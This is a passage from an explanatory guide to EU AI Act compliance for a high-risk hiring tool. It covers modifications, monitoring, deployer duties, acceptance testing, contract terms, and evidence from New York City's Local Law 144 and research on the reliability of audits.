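| The provider replaces the general-purpose model, and accuracy changes markedly | Probably, unless planned | Earlier test results may no longer apply |

The Act is not entirely clear about which changes count as substantial modifications. The definition in Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while Recital 128 includes any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. The article is binding and the recital only helps to interpret it, but a company that relies on the article's narrower wording needs test results showing that compliance did not change.

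It is also unclear whether an improvement can be a substantial modification. If the company had found the career-break penalty after release, removing it would have affected compliance by improving it. Schnurr cites the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules, under which a modification is substantial if it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Under that test, a fix that only reduces bias would not be a substantial modification. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

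If the change does require a new assessment, the company need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to the Blue Guide.

### Planning changes in advance

The company can avoid some reassessments by describing future changes in the technical file before release. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) expressly excludes such predetermined changes from the definition of a substantial modification. "We may improve the model" is too vague to serve as a plan. A useful one might contain these terms:

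- Every three months, the company may retrain the scoring component on applications from the same countries and types of job.
- It may not add input fields or change what the labels mean.
- Each new version must pass the accuracy and bias tests, with the limits set for version 2.4.
- If a version fails, the previous one stays in use.

A broader plan covers more changes but requires more testing before release. The company must also compare each version with version 2.4, the one it assessed. If each of five retrainings lowers recall by one percentage point, no single drop looks serious, but together they reduce recall from 71% to 66%.

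### When is a changed system still the same system?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) draws on the philosophy of artefacts and proposes that an AI system remains the same if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and its level of performance against those commitments.

One of Ferrario's examples is a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new type of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Under Ferrario's test, it is a different system unless the provider had planned the changes, because it now has different commitments. A provider therefore can't rule out a substantial modification by measuring accuracy alone.

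Ferrario proposes combining the measures into one overall level, divided into a few broad bands, and considering a new assessment when a system drops into a lower band. Small fluctuations then wouldn't each trigger an alarm. But under the Act a system must meet each requirement, so better accuracy can't make up for discrimination. The bands could serve as an extra warning, but a company shouldn't use them to decide whether it complies.

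The Act also has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time count as the same one. Suppose the company sells version 2.4 under its own name and through a reseller that gives it a different name and interface. Ferrario's checklist compares the two systems' intended purposes, then their metrics and thresholds, and then their current results. If any of these differ, test evidence for one system does not apply to the other. Ferrario offers the checklist as a conceptual aid, not a validated compliance procedure. It is also better suited to deciding whether evidence can be reused than to finding faults, because if the two products share a scoring component, a bias in one is reason enough to investigate the other.

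### Monitoring, serious incidents and corrective action

Under Article 72, the company must collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life. It can use this data to measure things that were too expensive to measure before release. If employers process 10,000 applications a month and the company can lawfully obtain the group data, in less than three months it will have the 26,000 applications it needs to measure the gap to within one point. The monitoring plan should specify in advance what result would trigger an investigation.

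The European Union removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for monitoring plans, so the company can design its own plan. Where relevant, the company must also analyse how the tool interacts with other AI systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. A planned update that improves the first system can make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second.

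The company must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so discriminatory rankings can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt. Article 73 lets the company send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. During its investigation, the company may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it tells the authorities. Immediately overwriting the faulty version could therefore break the law, so the company should first save a copy of that version, its settings and its logs.

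Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think a released system is non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, even if no serious incident has occurred. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority and any notified body that issued a certificate.

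Suppose an employer reports in June 2028 that the tool ranks everyone on sick leave near the bottom. A new version might take three weeks to build and test, and withdrawing the tool from sale would not help applicants to employers that already use it. The company could switch off the scores that day and show CVs in order of arrival until the new version is ready. It should also ask employers to review recent rejections, because correcting the tool would not help people it has already ranked too low.

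## What should a company check before using a system it bought?

Suppose a German retailer with 1,800 employees, invented for this example, buys version 2.4 of the ranking tool for its head office. The tool comes with a CE marking, an EU declaration of conformity and instructions for use. This paperwork from the provider does not fulfil the retailer's own duties as a deployer under Article 26.

### What the declaration and the CE marking cover

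A provider uses the CE marking to indicate that its system conforms to the requirements, according to the definitions reproduced by Osborne Clarke. For a hiring tool, no outside body has checked that claim. The claim also applies only to the system's intended purpose, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use" in the provider's materials.

The provider tested the tool on applications for office and care jobs in Germany and Poland. The provider's declaration is no evidence of how the tool ranks warehouse workers, how it handles CVs submitted through the retailer's own application portal, or whether the retailer's recruiters notice the tool's mistakes. If the instructions limit the tool to office and care jobs, the retailer would also breach its duty to follow them by using the tool to hire warehouse workers.

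The retailer can start with the checks that Article 24 requires of distributors, who must verify that a system has the CE marking, a copy of the declaration of conformity and instructions before supplying it. A private employer has no such express duty, but it can compare the version and intended purpose in the declaration, the instructions and the EU database in a few minutes. A public authority must not use a system if it finds that the system is missing from the database.

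None of these documents includes the full test reports. The Act gives authorities, but not customers, a right to see the technical file, so the retailer needs a contractual right to the reports.

The retailer should also make sure that it remains a deployer. It would take on the provider's duties if it put its own brand on the tool or built its own agent to sift CVs. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), off-the-shelf tools with a specific function generally can't be substantially modified. A tool that employers can retrain may be an exception.

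### The deployer's duties, with evidence for each

*High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) noted that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 dealt only with classification and that guidance on compliance was still to come. The evidence and checks below are therefore suggestions for the retailer's internal auditor.

| Duty in Article 26 | Evidence | Auditor's check |
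|---|---|---|
| (1) Use the system according to the instructions | A list that assigns each instruction to a person or a setting | Compare the settings of ten rankings with the instructions |
| (2) Appoint overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Names, training results and the hours set aside for reading CVs | Ask a recruiter to override a ranking, and see whether she needs permission |
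| (4) Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative | A description of what the portal sends to the tool | Compare 50 original CVs with the files the tool received |
| (5) Monitor the system and report problems | Monthly figures, limits that trigger action, and contacts at the provider and the authority | Report an invented problem, and time the response |
| (6) Keep logs under its control for at least six months | The storage setting and a sample export | Retrieve an old ranking, or check the setting if the tool is new |
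| (7) Inform workers' representatives and affected workers before use at the workplace | Dated notices | Compare the dates with that of the first ranking |
| (11) Inform people about whom the system makes or helps make decisions | The notice in the application form | Apply for a job, and look for the notice |

The two duties to inform people cover different groups. An employee who applies for another post at head office is an affected worker, while an outside applicant is covered only by the notice under paragraph 11. A works council may have stronger rights under national law, such as a say in whether the employer may introduce the tool. Article 2(11) allows such rules and collective agreements, so the retailer should settle whether any apply before it signs the contract.

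Deployers also have two duties on training. Article 4 requires them, like providers, to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf, such as an agency that screens applicants for the retailer. Article 26(2) is stricter for the people who oversee the system, who must have the competence their task requires.

Article 26(5) distinguishes three situations:

- During normal use, the retailer monitors the tool and, where relevant, passes what it learns to the provider.
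- If it has reason to think that the tool may present a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.
- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the retailer itself.

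The retailer may have to stop using the tool without notice, so the auditor should ask how the retailer would hire people in the meantime. If it has cut its recruitment team from six people to two, managers may hesitate to switch the tool off, even when the law requires it.

### Who must assess the impact on fundamental rights?

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for nearly all uses in Annex III. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Recital 96 links public services to areas such as education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice.

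An ordinary private employer is therefore usually outside Article 27, and so is the retailer. A city council that buys the same tool must do the assessment. A private hospital probably must too, because the wording covers organisations that provide a public service, even when they use the tool for recruitment. A bank must assess its credit-scoring system, but that does not mean it must assess its hiring tool.

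The retailer may still need a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires when processing personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. If so, Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the retailer to use the information in the provider's instructions for the assessment.

Article 27(1) lists six things the fundamental rights assessment must contain. The entries below are for a hypothetical city council, and the last column shows what its data protection assessment may already cover.

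| Required content | The council's entry | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which it will use the system | The steps from the online form to the interview, and who decides at each one | The flow of data |
| (b) The period and frequency of use | About 60 vacancies a year from September 2028 | Probably little |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including those with disabilities or foreign diplomas | The people whose data it processes |
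| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | Applicants with translated CVs may miss interviews, because the tool is less accurate for them | Risks from the use of personal data |
| (e) Human oversight under the instructions | A recruiter reads the CV of everyone with the required licence | Safeguards against automated decisions |
| (f) What it will do if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | Stop the tool, reread the CVs and reply to complaints within 14 days | The procedure for data protection complaints |

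Before July 2026, Article 27(4) provided that the fundamental rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. Under the amended text, the council may refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them in, but it must still cover all six points. In similar cases, it can also rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider, although a provider is unlikely to know how the council handles complaints.

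The council must send the results to the market surveillance authority with a completed official template, which is still a draft. The AI Office published the draft on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to use the final version, and the duty applies from 2 December 2027. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), so the council can start collecting its answers under the six headings now.

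Other documents can help, but they do not replace the official template. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two assessments in a 64-page document, with a section on whether each is necessary. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes a guide from two human rights organisations, meant to make the assessment more than a formality. The retailer could use either one voluntarily. Points (c) and (d) would be the most useful, because they would show which applicants the retailer's own test needs to include.

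### A local acceptance test

In a local acceptance test, the buyer tries the system on its own cases before relying on it. Article 26 does not expressly require one, but without it the retailer has only the provider's figures. In this invented example, the test runs as follows:

1. The retailer picks 12 closed head-office vacancies at random, with 50 applications each. It includes every applicant for each vacancy, because a ranking depends on who else applied. Its data protection officer confirms that it may reuse the applications.
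2. Two recruiters who did not handle these vacancies choose the ten applicants they would invite for each one. They see neither the tool's ranking nor the original decision.
3. The applications pass through the retailer's portal to a test copy of the tool, with the settings the retailer plans to use.
4. The retailer compares the tool's top ten with the recruiters' choices. It decided beforehand to accept the tool only if its recall, the share of the recruiters' choices that reach the top ten, is at least 65%.

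The tool includes 66 of the 120 applicants the recruiters chose, a recall of 55%. In the provider's test of version 2.4, the recall was 71%, or 142 of 200. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 120 + 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 200) = 0.056, or 5.6 points

The 95% interval for the 16-point difference runs from about 5 to 27 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The tool and the recruiters agree on 492 of the 600 applications, or 82%, which looks close to the provider's 87%, so checking only overall agreement would have hidden much of the problem.

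The test is too small to check for bias. With 300 women and 300 men and a shortlisting rate of 20%, the margin of error for the difference between the women's and men's rates is about 6.4 percentage points. After 6,000 applications, it would be about 2 points. The retailer therefore needs the provider's larger bias test at first, and its own monitoring later.

The retailer can still test its settings. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) states that bias can also result from what deployers do. Requiring "native-level German" for every post, for example, could exclude qualified immigrants even if the provider's tool is fair. The retailer can run the test with and without that setting to see whom the setting excludes.

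The retailer's recruiters should also take a planted-error test, because the provider's results come from other people working under other conditions.

### What to do when the results differ from the provider's

The retailer postpones the launch and looks for the cause before blaming the tool.

| Possible cause | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's portal alters the CVs | Compare the original files with those the tool received | Repair the portal |
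| The version or settings differ | Score the provider's 50 reference CVs, and compare the results with the provider's | Correct the installation |
| The recruiters apply a different standard | Ask them to judge some of the provider's test applications | Agree on what makes an applicant suitable, and judge again |
| The applicants or jobs differ | Compare the results by occupation and type of CV | Use the tool only where it works, and tell the provider |
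| The tool has a fault | Ask the provider to reproduce the result with the same files | Wait for a corrected version, or cancel the purchase |

Here the reference CVs get the expected scores, so the installation is probably correct. But the portal cuts off every CV after the second page. Among the applicants the recruiters chose, the tool put 54 of the 75 with shorter CVs (72%) in its top ten, but only 12 of the 45 with longer ones (27%). The provider could not have found this problem in its own test, and the retailer would have breached its duty on input data by using the tool.

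After repairing the portal, the retailer reruns all 12 vacancies rather than only the long CVs, because every applicant who moves up pushes someone else down. The tool now includes 84 of the 120 applicants, or 70%, with an interval of about 62% to 78%. This meets the retailer's limit and is consistent with the provider's figure. Testing a few new vacancies would show whether the repair also works on files the retailer did not use to find the problem.

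If a fault in the tool had caused the problem, the retailer should have sent the provider the affected files, with personal details removed, and kept its own copy of the results. A fault that harmed a particular group could also affect other employers, so a careful buyer would report it to the market surveillance authority, even if it had not yet used the tool for real decisions.

### Contract terms that secure evidence

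A promise that the provider "complies with the AI Act" may support a claim for damages, but it does not give the retailer a single test result. More useful terms would include:

- The full test reports for the version on sale and for each later version, including results by group and a description of the test data.
- At least 30 days' notice of changes to the tool or the licensed model, and access to the old version while the retailer repeats its test.
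- A test copy, a set of reference CVs with expected scores, and permission to share the results with authorities and workers' representatives.
- Access to the logs in a readable format for as long as the retailer needs them, including after the contract ends.
- Help with investigations, with a named contact, a deadline for replies and a duty to preserve the version involved.
- Prompt notice of serious incidents and corrective measures at other customers.
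- The right to suspend use without a penalty if the retailer suspects a risk.

The notice period has to cover the time the retailer needs for testing. If its acceptance test takes six weeks, 30 days' notice is enough only if the old version stays available until the test is finished. The contract should also allow urgent security updates without the full notice, as long as the provider explains what it changed and the retailer can test the update afterwards.

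The existing model clauses for public purchasers of AI may be a better starting point for filling this gap, even for a private company. The voluntary model terms that the AI Office may publish under Article 25(4) would not fill it, because they concern contracts between providers and their suppliers.

A small employer may have to accept standard terms, but it can still send its questions before signing, keep the written answers and run the acceptance test during a trial period. If the provider offers neither test reports nor a trial, the employer would be relying on a declaration it cannot check, and should consider another supplier.

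## How far can these audits be trusted?

The provider of a hiring tool checks its own work and then signs its declaration. Critics object that the company profits from a favourable result, that the requirements are vague enough for it to reach that result, and that it doesn't have to publish its assessment. Defenders reply that the company knows its system best, that outside assessors are expensive and scarce, and that the threat of inspections and fines gives the company a reason to be honest.

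The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so there is no record of assessments under the AI Act to settle the dispute. The best evidence comes from a similar law in New York City and from studies of how assessors work.

### Does an independent auditor remove the conflict of interest?

A manager who has promised customers a launch date has a reason to interpret a borderline test result favourably. An outside assessor has no launch date to meet, but it usually depends on the provider for its fee. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

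*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) cites research on air pollution that found fabricated data from third-party auditors as well as from the regulated firms. The paper itself studies New York City's Local Law 144, which has required independent audits of hiring software since July 2023.

The law requires employers that use such software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get that group's "impact ratio".

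In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output decisive weight, and each employer judges this for itself, so those with no documents may not have been breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

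Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the US four-fifths threshold. But auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many tools on the market score below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but their findings fit that explanation.

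### How good were New York's audits?

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Of this larger collection, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The researchers also found serious problems with the data behind the ratios.

Race or sex was unknown for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Including these applicants could change the impact ratio. In an invented example, a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. Another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 450 ÷ 1,400 = 32%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64.

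Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, because applicants whose group is unknown rarely all belong to the same one. If they resembled the applicants whose group was known, the share would fall to 28%.

Some auditors used artificial test data, which the law allows when there are too few real applications. At least one used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so the results didn't measure anything about the tool. Auditors also disagreed on how to calculate the ratio. It can't exceed 1 under the legal definition, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio that did.

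The city's enforcement was weak too. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department responsible for the law had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

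New York's experience suggests that requiring outside auditors is not a complete remedy. The law required auditors to be independent and prescribed a formula, yet many of the audits were poor evidence. The study doesn't show whether self-assessment would have worked better, because it had no comparison group of companies that audited themselves.

### How does New York's law differ from the AI Act?

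| | Local Law 144 | AI Act, for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility | The employer | The provider |
| Check | An independent auditor, every year | The provider, before release and after a substantial modification |
| Subject | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | All the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 |
| Required result | None, as long as the employer publishes the figures | The system meets every requirement |
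| Public information | A summary of the audit | The declaration and instructions in the EU database, without the test reports |
| Scope | Depends on the weight the employer gives the output | Depends mainly on the tool's intended purpose |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | €15 million or 3% of turnover for most breaches, with lower limits for smaller companies |

The AI Act avoids some of New York's problems. An employer can't take a ranking tool out of the high-risk category by promising that a recruiter makes the final decision. The Act also places most duties on the company that built the tool and has the data, whereas in New York, employers and their auditors typically had no direct access to the vendor's training data.

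Null compliance could still occur in the EU. A provider that claims an exemption for its tool must register the tool, but one that decides its tool falls outside Annex III altogether leaves no entry in the database. An outsider would have to examine the tool and its sales material to tell whether the provider was right.

The objection about unpublished reports is stronger. Gerchick and colleagues could find the random scores and missing data only because the audits were public. Under the AI Act, researchers could read a provider's accuracy figures in the instructions, but they would have no right to see the test reports behind those figures.

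However, employers have a reason to keep poor results secret. New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, but publishing a low one could help a rejected applicant sue. A provider under the AI Act could reduce this problem by giving the full report only to the authorities and publishing its test method, the amount of missing data and the main results.

### Would two assessors reach the same conclusion?

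If the requirements are vague, two competent people may disagree about the same file. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIReg-Bench* while building a benchmark for language models. They had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Each excerpt dealt with Article 9, 10, 12, 14 or 15 of the Act. Three people from a team of six law students, law graduates and lawyers rated how likely each excerpt was to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

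The researchers measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They got 0.651, which they consider moderate but too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict rater and one unusually lenient one, and alpha rose to 0.786 without them. The raters disagreed most, on average, about data (Article 10) and about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The widest split was over a credit-scoring system's risk management, which one rater scored 1 and the other two scored 5.

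The same study compared scores from ten language models with the median human score. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest model, o3 mini, tended to score too high, with 54% of the excerpts above the median and only 2% below it. These models date from 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Even a perfect match with the median would hide disagreement among the human scorers, because scores of 1, 5 and 5 have a median of 5.

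Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) evaluated TERE4AI in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*. The tool reads a system's documentation and writes requirements for it, each linked to the Act. In November 2026 they ran it on an open-source CV-ranking tool and on a tool that outlines body parts in medical scans, and it produced 250 requirements. Five AI ethics experts, none acting as a legal assessor, rated a random sample of 37 of the requirements for Articles 9 to 15.

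A majority of the experts gave all 37 requirements a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness and for completeness. Pairs of experts agreed 91% of the time on whether a requirement should score high for correctness, but alpha, which also counts the difference between a 4 and a 5, was −0.13. The two figures are compatible because about 95% of the scores were high, and two people who gave high scores at random at that rate would agree about 91% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The ratings therefore show that the experts found few faults, but not that they would agree on which requirements were weakest.

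A second language model was used as a judge, and its correctness scores matched the majority's on all 37 requirements, but so would high scores for every requirement. On clarity, the model's scores matched the majority's on 31 requirements, whereas high scores throughout would have matched on 35. A company that wants to use a language model to review its technical file should therefore plant known gaps in a copy of the file and count how many the model detects.

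The experts also judged how the Act classifies each system. All five considered the CV-ranking tool high-risk. For the scan tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't decide. Disagreement about classification matters more than a difference of one point on a scale, because a provider can't sell a prohibited system.

AIReg-Bench used invented documents, and the TERE4AI experts saw only the requirements the tool had written, so they could not mark it down for any it had left out. Even so, AIReg-Bench supports the objection that the requirements are vague. Vagueness is a problem for outside assessors as well as for companies, so switching from one to the other wouldn't solve it. Buscemi and colleagues attribute fragmented compliance work partly to the lack of a shared list of checks for each legal duty. Until standards include one, a company can have two people assess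 the same evidence separately and record where they differ.

### What do auditors miss when their access is limited?

An auditor with black-box access can only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) compares this with two fuller kinds of access. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings, including its parameters, so the auditor can attack it more effectively and study how it produces its results. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system, such as its code, data, documentation and internal test results, which helps the auditor choose better tests.

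The ranking tool's penalty for career breaks shows the difference. An auditor who could only upload CVs might have repeated the company's parental-leave test on version 2.3 and passed the tool, because every leave in the test had already ended. Given a list of the scoring component's input fields, the auditor would have seen "months since last job" and had a reason to test CVs from people who were still on leave. With access to the component's parameters, the auditor could also have measured how strongly that field affected the score.

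Auditors who see only documents, by contrast, cannot check whether the system works as described. The technical file may describe a log that records every ranking, but only a test would reveal that the tool keeps ranking when the log storage is full. TERE4AI reads only documentation, not code, and for the CV-ranking tool it could not establish 38 of the 44 facts it looks for. Five of the 18 requirements the experts rated for that tool also referred to program files that none of the experts had opened.

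This evidence supports the argument that the company's own staff are best placed to examine the system. Outsiders often struggle to do so, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access to data among the obstacles auditors frequently meet. New York's rules did not solve this problem. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

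But people with access can still fail to check the right things. The engineers in the example could see every input field and still missed the penalty. An outside auditor with the same access as the engineers would be more useful to a company than an outsider who sees only outputs, or an internal review alone. For the licensed model, even that auditor may have only black-box access, since the supplier keeps the parameters. The audit report should state what the auditor could and couldn't examine, because Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know this to interpret the results.

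### What does an assessment cost?

Published estimates vary widely. The first three below come from 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, and Marino and colleagues quote them in their introduction.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| European Commission (2021) | Up to two and a half days for an assessment |
| Haataja and Bryson (2021) | €7,500 per AI system |
| Laurer and colleagues (2021) | Up to 17% of the total cost of an AI project |
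| European Commission, according to Mills | €23,850 to €40,400 per system, for certain high-risk systems |

The last range comes from a news site article, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A company should find the Commission's own calculation before using that range in a budget.

The estimates probably count different work. If €7,500 is 17% of a project's cost, the whole project costs about €44,000, which is very little for a commercial hiring tool. Two and a half days may be enough to compare a complete technical file with the requirements, but not to produce the evidence. The panel test of 1,000 applications could by itself take three recruiters a combined 50 hours.

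The quality management system needs a separate budget, because its cost depends on what the company already has and how many products share it. For example, a hypothetical company that spends €150,000 on setting one up would spend €15,000 per system if it sold ten high-risk systems, but the full €150,000 if it sold only one. A per-system estimate that doesn't state how many systems share the cost could be far too low for a company with a single product.

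These figures don't show how much a company saves by assessing itself. It avoids an outside assessor's fee but still has to pay for the tests and documents, so it saves less than the total cost of compliance, which critics of regulation sometimes quote.

### Are there enough assessors and inspectors?

The shortage of people qualified to assess AI systems is a practical argument for letting companies assess their own. Requiring a certificate for every hiring tool would add to the workload of notified bodies, and even a full count of those bodies wouldn't show how many assessments they could complete in a year. The same shortage weakens the argument that later inspections will keep companies honest.

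AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that 36 officials were responsible for EU-level enforcement when the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026. Eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise this to 160 by 2030. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. These figures cover EU officials, but a national authority would normally inspect the ranking tool. National capacity is harder to judge, although Buscemi and colleagues describe member states as unevenly prepared.

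The threat of a fine depends on how likely inspections are to catch a violation. Suppose the example company could save €100,000 by skipping tests, and risks its maximum fine of €1.8 million. If it cared only about money, the fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught and fined were above 100,000 ÷ 1,800,000, or about one in 18. With a fine of €300,000, the chance would have to be above one in three. A forced withdrawal or the loss of customers would add to the deterrent, but both also depend on someone discovering the problem.

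AI Founders predicts that enforcement will be selective at first and will follow complaints. New York's misrouted calls show that complaints can fail to reach the authority. Applicants may also have nothing specific to report, because someone ranked 140th sees her rejection but not how the tool ranked everyone else. Regulators could find problems with such tools without waiting for complaints by requesting test reports from a random sample of providers.
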